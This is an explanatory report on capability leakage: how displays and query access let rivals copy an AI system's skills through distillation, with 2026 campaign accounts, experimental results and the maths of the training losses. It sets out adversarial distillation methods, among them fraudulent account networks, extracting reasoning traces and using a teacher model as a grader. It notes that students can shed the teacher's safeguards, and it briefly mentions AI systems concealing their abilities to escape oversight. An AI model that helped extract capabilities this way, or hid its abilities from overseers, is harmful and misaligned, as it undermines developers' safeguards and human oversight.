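# Capability leakage: when showing what an AI can do teaches a rival to do it

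## What it means to show a capability to a rival that can learn

Capability leakage is the part of a capability that a rival acquires by observing it in use. It becomes a problem when an actor gives a display (any act that lets a rival watch the capability at work) to deter an attack or win a concession, and the rival can learn from it. States run this risk when they show weapons, as do AI companies when they sell access to a system whose answers a competitor can store and train on.

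Suppose two AI systems work for two organisations in dispute, and one of them, the demonstrator, has reason to expect an attack from the other. To deter it, the demonstrator breaks into a test network while its rival watches. Within an hour it goes from an ordinary user's account to control of every machine. The rival drops its plans, but it keeps a recording of every command, error message and change of course after a failed attempt. The recording gives the rival worked examples of a skill it may have lacked, and it can train on them.

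### Why actors show strength and why they hide it

A capability can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. James Holmes (2020) recalls in *Article Review 145* that Henry Kissinger defined deterrence as the product of capability, will, and the opponent's belief in both, which means that deterrence is zero when that belief is zero.

Merely claiming the capability does not create the belief. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose one state can announce how strong it is without giving anything up, and another state then decides how much to demand of it. A weak state will make whichever announcement leads to the smallest demand as readily as a strong one will, so the listener, knowing this, learns nothing. A signal is informative only if a weaker actor might not wish to send it, and Fearon's examples include building weapons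 and mobilising troops. A live break-in is informative for a simpler reason, which is that a system without the skill cannot perform it.

Fearon's larger question was why rational leaders ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided. In his example, two states bargain over $100, and war would cost each of them $20. A state that is sure of victory values war at $80, so it will accept no less. If both are sure, they want $160 in total, and no peaceful split exists. Sharing what they know about their own strength would bring their estimates together and reveal a deal that both prefer to fighting, so something must stop them from sharing it.

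Part of the answer is that states are tempted to bluff. The other part is that revealing strength can reduce it. Fearon argues that a state may conceal what it can do because revealing it would leave the state militarily vulnerable or spoil a first strike. He gives the example of Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance, provided it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. If the Russians had known this too, they might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have made winning less likely.

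Suppose that, in the $100 example, the demonstrator would win a war with probability 0.7, so that war is worth $50 to it after $20 in costs (these figures are illustrative and not Fearon's). Its rival puts its own chances at 0.8 and so values war at $60. Together these values exceed $100, so no split satisfies both sides and they fight. A display that corrects the rival's estimate of its own chances to 0.3 lowers its value for war to $10, and the demonstrator can then bargain for anything between $50 and $90. But if the display also teaches the rival enough to even the odds, war is worth $30 to each side, and the demonstrator's range falls to between $30 and $70. The display still prevents war, but any settlement below $50 leaves the demonstrator worse off than if it had shown nothing and fought.

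Fearon wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theoretical logic of concealment, and he claimed only that it seemed plausible. The danger he describes is also narrower than the one in the break-in case. Japan's plan would have suffered if Russia had prepared for it, but the example doesn't depend on Russia copying it.

### Three losses from one display

The demonstrator risks three different losses, which are easy to confuse. The rival may learn only that such a break-in is possible, which can matter a good deal if, for instance, its developers had dismissed automated intrusion as a dead end and now go back to it. The rival may instead prepare a countermeasure without acquiring the capability, by finding the flaw that the demonstrator used and repairing it on its own machines. Or it may acquire the skill and start breaking into networks itself.

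Capability leakage occurs only when the rival acquires the skill itself. One way to tell this from a countermeasure is to ask what the rival can now do to a third party. Repairing its own machines makes a rival safer but no more dangerous, while acquiring the skill lets it use that skill against anyone, including the demonstrator. The rival can learn how to do both from the same few lines of the recording, because the commands that exploit a flaw also show where the flaw is.

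Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, consider weapons that depend on secrecy, where the loss from revealing one is that rivals can develop countermeasures. If the rival can learn from data, the demonstrator also loses through leakage. How much it loses this way depends on its lead, meaning the time the rival would have needed to reach the same capability without observing it. If the rival was a month away from working out the break-in alone, the display gave away at most a month, but if it was three years away, the display may have given away most of what made the demonstrator worth fearing. In that case, the choice between showing and hiding depends on whether the deterrence was worth that loss.

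### How a recording becomes a skill

In this report, an AI model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as text, into an output, such as more text or a command to a computer. Training sets those numbers. A program compares the model's output with an example, or scores it, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next output comes closer to the example or scores higher. It repeats this a very large number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

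The recording of the break-in can supply such examples. The rival's developers split it into steps, each pairing what was on the demonstrator's screen with the command it issued next. They then fine-tune their own model until it tends to produce the recorded command in the recorded situation. This is imitation learning, which means learning to act by copying recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. A model that has learned to repeat the recording has not necessarily learned to break into a different network, so how much the rival gains depends heavily on how well the learned behaviour transfers.

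Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is not improper in itself, and developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, reserves the word "adversarial" for covert or indirect access that often breaks the teacher's terms of use. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) warns that the student can pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and so help with a cyberattack that the teacher would refuse to assist.

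### What the rival gets to see

How much a student could learn from a display depends first on what the display exposes. The table is ordered from least exposure to most.

| What the rival observes | In the break-in case | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| The result | The network falls | Knowledge that the feat is possible |
| The finished output | The program that the demonstrator wrote and ran | A tool to study or reuse, without the route that led to it |
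| The sequence of actions | Every command and every reply from the machines, in order | Examples of what to do in each situation |
| The reasoning trace | The text that the model produced before each command | Reasons for a choice, and options that the model considered and dropped |
| Answers to its own questions | Replies to whatever the rival asks, as often as it asks | Examples chosen to fill the gaps in its own skill |

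A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before it answers. Companies usually hide it from users or show only a summary, partly because it makes good training material. According to OpenAI, the trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out. An ordinary user of OpenAI's models sees final responses, the model's interactions with tools and reasoning summaries. In the table's terms, these are the finished output, much of the sequence of actions and a less detailed version of the trace.

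More exposure does not always mean more learning. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the teacher's exact reasoning traces and the other with only what a normal user sees. *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKdiario, 2026) reports that the copy with the exact traces usually did better after an initial round of fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation that OpenAI tested. With less computation, the other copy did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result is at least a reason not to read the table as a fixed measure of how much a rival learns from each kind of exposure.

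The demonstrator cannot simply choose the top row, because a rival that sees only the result has reason to suspect a trick. Perhaps somebody planted the password beforehand. Letting the rival follow the commands would answer that suspicion, but it would also give the rival material to imitate. The purpose of the display therefore creates pressure to show more than the demonstrator would like.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) considers disclosure that goes further than anything in the table. It suggests that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, hypothetical systems with broadly human-level ability or better) could make copies of themselves and let a counterpart inspect the copies until it understood the AGIs' commitments. This might remove the private information that Fearon blames for war. But a counterpart free to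 inspect a copy could presumably also run it, question it and train on its answers. If so, the most credible form of disclosure would also leak the most capability, though this is an inference about systems that do not exist yet.

### A single display and query access

Query access, the last row of the table, differs in kind from the others because it lets a rival repeatedly ask a model questions of its choice. In a single display, the demonstrator decides what happens and when it stops. A demonstrator that breaks into ten networks in a year gives its rival ten recordings, but the rival cannot ask what the AI would have done if the password on the second machine had been different. With query access, the rival could ask that and a thousand variations of it.

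A rival could also ask the teacher model for help with its own attempts. The methods in the Frontier Model Forum brief include giving the teacher a draft chain of reasoning to criticise and improve, and asking it to grade work and explain the grade in full. A rival that can only watch the teacher can't use either method. The brief also says that the student's eventual abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developers can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

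Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, in which more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that used an extraction pattern (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, 2026). OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Even 16,000 requests are far more than one recording of one break-in. Evidence that a student improved after millions of exchanges does not by itself show that it would improve after watching once.

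### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what anyone knows about leakage between AI models comes from companies that monitor their own customers and have a commercial interest in the subject. These companies can count the suspicious requests that reach their servers, but they cannot see what models the senders trained afterwards or how much better those models became.

Outside researchers also struggle to prove that one model learned from another. A group that included researchers from the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute gave several openly available models the first few words of hidden reasoning traces from proprietary ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 in particular continued the traces in a strikingly similar way, while a DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines showed no such resemblance to Anthropic's Claude Opus. *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be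 extracted?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the researchers nonetheless wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation. Experiments like OpenAI's, in which one developer controls both teacher and student, avoid this problem, but they measure what a student can learn under chosen conditions rather than what a rival did learn.

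The other evidence comes from states, which have long experience deciding what to show each other. But their rivals are governments and armies, which, unlike an AI model, can't be fine-tuned on a recording of what they were shown.

No documented case shows an AI system hiding a skill from a rival AI to stop the rival copying it, so any claim that one would do so is an inference from how companies and states behave. Research on AI systems that conceal their abilities, such as the survey *AI Deception* (2025), treats concealment as a way of escaping human oversight. Hiding skills from rivals could appear in settings like the one Futurism described in February 2026, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which competing AI agents each run a vending machine at the same location.

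The nearest thing to concealment between machines is a simulated game in *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025). An attacker plans a path to its goal using a simplified map of the terrain, and a defender tries to infer that map from the attacker's movements to place barriers in its way. Hiding the map improved the attacker's results, and this behaviour emerged from the optimisation without anyone prescribing it. But the defender can only block the attacker and cannot acquire its skill, so the attacker risks being countered but not copied, much as Japan did in 1904.

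## How a model's outputs become a rival's training data

In that simulated game, the defender could only put barriers in the attacker's way. A company that can query a rival's AI model can do more, because it can store the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. Helen Toner (2026) notes in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its cheap and fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models in the same way.

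### Choosing questions and collecting answers

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes in detail how to train one model well on another's outputs. It comes from OpenThoughts, a project that builds free training sets for reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer). The team ran more than 1,000 experiments. In a typical one, they put 31,600 questions to a teacher model, trained a small student model on the answers and tested the student in mathematics, programming and science. The student had 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

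Only a rival with query access can choose the questions, and the choice mattered a great deal. Among 27 sources of programming questions, the student trained on the best scored 17 points higher on average than the one trained on the worst. Two good sources beat a mixture of sixteen. The team gained another 4 to 6 points in mathematics and programming by having a model pick questions that were hard or that drew long answers.

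Next, the copier collects the teacher's answers. A model picks each piece of its answer partly by chance, so the same question can yield a different solution each time. The OpenThoughts team could enlarge a training set at least sixteenfold by asking for several answers to each question, and training on the larger sets produced markedly better students.

Copiers then usually discard bad answers. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see if it works. When no such check exists, the copier can ask another model to judge, or keep the most common answer from several attempts. The OpenThoughts team tried many of these filters, and none improved the student significantly. If that holds more widely, a rival can learn from a teacher's answers without being able to tell which ones are right. The rival may not need the strongest teacher either.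 The model QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the tests the team cared about, but students trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better.

### What the student learns to predict

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on a teacher's answer means raising the probability that the student gives to the tokens the teacher wrote. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student's loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

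L = −[log p_S(y₁ | x) + log p_S(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p_S(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

This is the cross-entropy loss, where p_S is the probability that the student gives to a token, given everything before it. Suppose the recording of the break-in shows an error message and then a command, which we treat as a single token. The command adds 4.6 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.01, 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and nothing if the probability is 1.

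The cross-entropy loss uses only what the teacher wrote, but the teacher's own probabilities contain more information. Suppose that after the error message the teacher gave a probability of 0.6 to command A, 0.3 to command B and 0.1 to command C, and then issued A. A student that gives 0.6 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.3 to C has the same loss on this step as one that matches the teacher exactly, although it has the two fallback commands the wrong way round. A copier that can see the teacher's probabilities can correct this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

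KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) × [log p_T(v) − log p_S(v)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and p_T is the probability the teacher gives that token. The divergence is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. For the student that confused B and C, the divergence is 0.22.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain how the two losses are related in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*. They start from the KL divergence over whole answers instead of single tokens. One part depends only on the teacher, so the copier can ignore it when training the student. The other part is the student's log-probability for each possible answer, weighted by how likely the teacher is to give that answer. Adding this up over every possible answer is infeasible, so the copier takes one answer from the teacher and gives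 it all the weight, which reduces the formula to the cross-entropy loss.

Training on the teacher's text is therefore a rough way of matching its probabilities, and the match improves with more samples. A rival with one recording sees only command A. If it could send the teacher the same error message 1,000 times, it would see command B about 300 times and could learn that B is a good fallback.

Rivals usually have to work from the text a model produces. Companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers. AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that these APIs don't expose the information needed to match a teacher's probabilities. Yan and colleagues write that direct matching also fails if the two models divide text into different tokens.

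### Learning from the student's own attempts

During training on recorded answers, the student predicts each step from the teacher's earlier steps. When it works alone, it has to continue from its own steps, including its mistakes. If its third command locks an account that the teacher never locked, the recording contains no example of what to do next, and one error can lead to several more. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

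In on-policy distillation, the student writes a complete answer, and the teacher then provides its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student receives corrections in situations that its own mistakes created. Alibaba has used this method for Qwen3, and Google has used it for Gemma. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, which a company has for its own models but usually not for a competitor's.

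Text alone can still supply part of the benefit. Yan and colleagues had a partly trained student model answer questions. They cut off its answers at random points and asked the teacher model to finish them. They then trained the student on the continuations that passed their quality checks, and a small amount of this data improved its results and made its answers more concise. The Frontier Model Forum brief describes another method, in which the copier trains a third model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. The copier then trains the student until the third model can no longer tell them apart.

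A rival can also use the teacher as a grader for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the student is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A few lines of code can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether someone has converted a large program into another programming language with all its features intact. The conversion example comes from *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria so that its grades could serve as the scores for this kind of training.

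A grader can pass on skill without performing the task. The student learns which of its own attempts came closest to a good solution, without ever seeing one. In the break-in case, a demonstrator that refused to attack any network but agreed to grade its rival's attempts would probably still make the rival better at breaking in.

### What copying saves

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, compares copying with independent learning. DeepSeek trained two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter base model, the first on about 800,000 samples generated with R1 and the second by reinforcement learning alone. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, the first scored 72.6% and the second 47.0%. R1 itself scored 79.8%.

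The comparison measures what copying saves the student, but leaves out what DeepSeek had already spent training R1, which learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning. A longer training run might also have raised the score of the version trained without R1's outputs. Even so, the student scored within about seven points of R1 without any reinforcement learning of its own.

Smaller students kept less of R1's skill. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the scores of R1's other students on the same competition: 69.7% for one with 14 billion parameters, 55.5% for one with 7 billion, and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion. A rival with little computing power may therefore record all the outputs it needs and still be unable to fit the skill into a model small enough for it to run.

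Results also depend on the number of examples, as the published figures for OpenThoughts illustrate. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 46% on three mathematics tests. Training on the best selection of 31,600 mathematics questions brought the average to 66%, a gain of 20 points. The final training set, OpenThoughts3, was nearly forty times as large, with 1.2 million examples across three subjects, and brought the average to 84%, another 18 points higher. Some of the second gain probably came from a better teacher, which the team had switched to by then.

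Training on one subject can also change a student's skill in others. In the same figures, the student trained on mathematics alone gained about 19 points in science and lost about 4 in programming. A demonstrator that displayed only a harmless subject could therefore give away some skill in another, though it couldn't predict which one from this result.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a company with a tenth of its competitors' computing power match a broad range of a leading model's abilities with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. It describes the evidence as patchy. The reduction can be far larger on a single test. For one set of mathematics problems, models trained on R1's outputs needed a hundredth or less of the initial training that models without R1's help would have needed for the same score. This matters for the break-in case, where a rival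 wants only one of the demonstrator's skills.

Sceptics reply that copying mostly provides a starting point. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. This training needs at least an occasional success to reward. Examples from a teacher model supply the first successes, but a developer can often get them without a teacher by generating many attempts and training on the best ones, which takes extra computation. DeepSeek itself trained one early version of its reasoning model without any worked examples.

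The results from OpenThoughts fit this account. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, trained only by copying, averaged 42.9% across twelve tests. Two other teams trained it further by reinforcement learning, which raised the average to 52.9% and 51.6%. But OpenThoughts' own student, trained by copying alone on a larger and better training set, averaged 55.3%. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the only way to improve on a first round of copying, at least for small models.

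If the sceptics are right about first successes, a display's value to a rival depends on how capable the rival's AI already is. A recording could give a start to an AI that never succeeds, since it has no successes of its own to learn from, whereas one that already breaks into one network in a thousand attempts can improve by practising, and the recording would save it some time. The demonstrator may find it hard to know which kind of rival it faces.

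### The campaigns of 2026

According to Anthropic's February account, three laboratories used Claude on very different scales. In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of exceeding them all in what it called the "largest known distillation attack" against its models, as Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy organisation SCSP, compiles the counts and stresses that they are Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

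| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Skills that Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning during multi-step tasks, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
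| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers on politically sensitive subjects that would pass censorship |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories bought access from resellers, which spread the requests over networks of fraudulent accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request could look ordinary, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the copying. Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. It says this data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

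MiniMax's campaign also shows how fast a copier can react. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and released a new Claude model while the campaign was still running. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A company that sells access to a new capability may therefore have only a day before a rival starts collecting examples. The rival still has to train a model on them, and Epoch AI uses three months as a rough figure for a new training run.

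The counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much text each exchange contained. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in total for Moonshot and MiniMax. He thinks this could meaningfully improve a model, since his own team used about 20 billion tokens of such examples for the open model Olmo 3. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had a negligible effect at most. He also warns that quantity is a crude measure, because researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers.

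In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same month, OpenAI published its account of the July attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the attempts began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, and that OpenAI had fully disrupted them by 28 July. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the effort, but that it could not tell whether all the operators it saw were a single actor.

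On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI joined the accusers with an advisory that names the four companies in the table, along with StepFun and Z.AI. According to the government technology outlet MeriTalk, the agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. They list versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory also says the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026) quotes the advisory's claim that the companies work "at an industrial scale", while also recognising distillation as a legitimate research technique.

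Chinese companies and officials deny these accusations or dispute that the conduct is wrong. Moonshot has denied the accusation about Kimi K3. The Chinese embassy called similar claims in an April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. At private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times.

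Reuters also examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, so its evidence doesn't depend on the American companies' logs. The documents describe Chinese researchers openly using American models to produce training material. In 2024, for example, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, but they don't instruct companies to copy American models. Together, the documents are good evidence that training on American models' outputs is widespread in China, though they don't confirm the American companies' figures.

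Both the accusers and the leading sceptics have interests in this dispute. Anthropic's February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has long supported such restrictions, which would hold back its competitors. In a later essay, it claimed that acting against both distillation and the evasion of chip controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The US government, another accuser, is competing with China over AI and trade. On the sceptics' side, the Zyphra essay acknowledges that its author's company trains on other models' outputs, and Lambert's team relied on similar data for Olmo 3.

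### How much of the rivals' progress comes from copying

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that estimate and one from Epoch AI, which put GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

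Such a lag is weak evidence about leakage by itself. Unlike a demonstrator's lead, it is the time the rival took with whatever help it had. That help may have included copied outputs, but also the rival's own inventions, published research, staff who changed employers and theft. Toner mentions a 2023 intrusion in which a hacker took information about OpenAI's technology from its internal communications, and the conviction of Linwei Ding for taking confidential files from Google, many of them about AI chips.

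Some of the help came only from learning that a feat was possible, which is a separate loss from leakage. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner showed it was possible. According to a source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared in 2022. DeepSeek did not need ChatGPT's outputs to change direction.

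An experiment could in principle separate these influences. According to CNAS, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't separate the influences either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. That could be because science and programming are easier to copy, or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into the skills that earn money.

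CNAS nevertheless concludes that copying matters a great deal, partly because so many competent companies would be making a strategic error if it did not help. But copying could be worthwhile without being decisive. The Zyphra essay suggests that Chinese developers copy from models because hiring human experts to write examples is slower and far more expensive. In that case, losing access would raise their costs without stopping their progress. CNAS sees China's weak market for expert-written data as a sign of dependence on American models, but according to the essay, such a market could grow quickly if Chinese companies needed it. The two mainly disagree about how quickly Chinese developers could replace the American models they copy from.

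Estimates of the overall effect vary accordingly. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, though she accepts that it clearly helps Chinese companies. She is not a competitor, but she served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

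Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the American companies' lead of three to six months could almost double without distillation. If he is right, copying has removed almost half of the lead they would otherwise have had. That is a large loss for a business that depends on having the best model for a few months at a time, though it is still a matter of months and took millions of exchanges to bring about.

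In July, Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told staff that it would not distil outside models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that distillation could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but would hardly let it overtake anyone. Zhang acknowledged that giving up the technique was causing ByteDance to fall behind, though he didn't say by how much. His admission is stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation because he had little to gain from making it. The Information reported a different motive for the ban, to avoid angering the White House.

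His doubt about overtaking is also questionable. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus model, even though much of Sonnet's strength came from distilling versions of Opus. A student model can pass its teacher if its developers add good data and further training, or if they release it sooner. A demonstrator therefore can't assume that a rival that learned by copying will always stay behind.

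A rougher test of Khan's estimate is now under way. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it doubts the effect will last. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to about nine months. But the US government has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed new models because it lacks chips. If the gap does widen, reduced copying and the chip shortage will both be plausible causes.

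## When a few demonstrations are enough

According to Anthropic, the companies that copied Claude collected millions of exchanges. Even the OpenThoughts team's routine experiments used 31,600 examples. But a demonstrator that only wants to deter its rival will show it one break-in, or perhaps ten if the rival is hard to convince. How much the rival learns from so few examples depends mostly on how close it already is to having the skill.

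### Teaching an ability and eliciting one

Teaching gives a model an ability it lacks, while elicitation brings out an ability it already has but does not show. Suppose the rival's model was trained on thousands of security manuals and learned every command in the recording, but stops whenever an attack fails. Fine-tuning on the recording could get it to try a second route, and it would then use what it had already learned. If its training data had not covered the software that the network runs, the recording would also have to supply that knowledge, and one recording contains very little of it.

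The line between drawing out an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one is blurred. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes an informal test. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do the task well, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate French as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. An ability that appears only after a little fine-tuning fails this test, yet it can hardly have come entirely from the examples. Much of the evidence on small training sets concerns abilities of this kind.

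If one demonstration is enough to elicit a skill, the rival might soon have found that skill anyway, in which case the demonstrator's lead was short and the demonstration gave away little. But a rival can also leave an ability unused for years because nobody thinks to look for it, and then a single demonstration could end a long lead.

### Training on about a thousand examples

In 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues trained a model on tens of thousands of examples from OpenAI's o1 models (*O1 Replication Journey*). It solved 13 of the 30 problems in that year's AIME. Within months, two teams did better with about a thousand examples and a smaller model.

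In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a reasoning trace and an answer for each from one of Google's Gemini models. They threw out badly formatted examples and most of the questions that a Qwen model could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 that covered 50 fields and tended to have long traces. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

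In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on only 817 examples. The table gives each team's scores before and after fine-tuning. The starting scores differ partly because the teams tested the model differently.

| | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (doctoral-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 92.6% | 49.0% → 56.6% |
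| LIMO | 817 | 16.5% → 57.1% | 79.4% → 94.8% | 48.0% → 66.7% |

The s1 team raised the model's AIME score further, to 56.7%, without more training. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" to its trace, which often led it to check and correct its answer. The Gemini model that had supplied the examples scored 60.0%.

Both teams explain these gains as elicitation. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens in Qwen's initial training already included a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Their data supports this, since by their own grading only 53.6% of the answers in the training set were correct. A model that improves by training on such answers is probably learning a way of working, such as reasoning at length and checking each step, more than mathematical facts. *Continually self-improving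 AI* (2026), which presents s1 as its own work, states the explanation more firmly and calls the ability "latent in pretrained weights".

Ye and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and design as the newer Qwen, but its initial training data was poorer, particularly in mathematics and programming. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. The same demonstrations can therefore help one rival far more than another.

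Both teams also needed a larger pool from which to select their thousand or so examples. Ye and colleagues selected their 817 problems from tens of millions. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead drew 1,000 examples at random from their own pool, their model scored 36.7% on AIME, and when they chose purely for variety it scored 26.7%, no better than before training. A rival that watches a display can't select the best examples from everything the demonstrator might have shown.

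A display meant to impress may also be good training material. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen separately on 500 easy problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME contests. The hardest set gave the best result, about 16 points above the worst. They also sorted solutions to the same problems by quality. Training on the best solutions, which explained and checked each step, beat training on the worst by about 15 points. An impressive break-in is likely to be a hard one, and a convincing one lets the rival follow every step. If these results carry over from mathematics, both qualities make the display better training material.

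Later work casts doubt on the idea that a model needs only a small set of examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1 team's next version, s1.1, replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on s1.1, on LIMO and on new sets that ranged from about 1,000 examples to over a million. The new sets gave better results across these sizes, and adding more examples helped a great deal. Training on the full 1.2 million examples raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 8.0% to 53.3%. The s1 paper leaves open whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which learned from 800,000.

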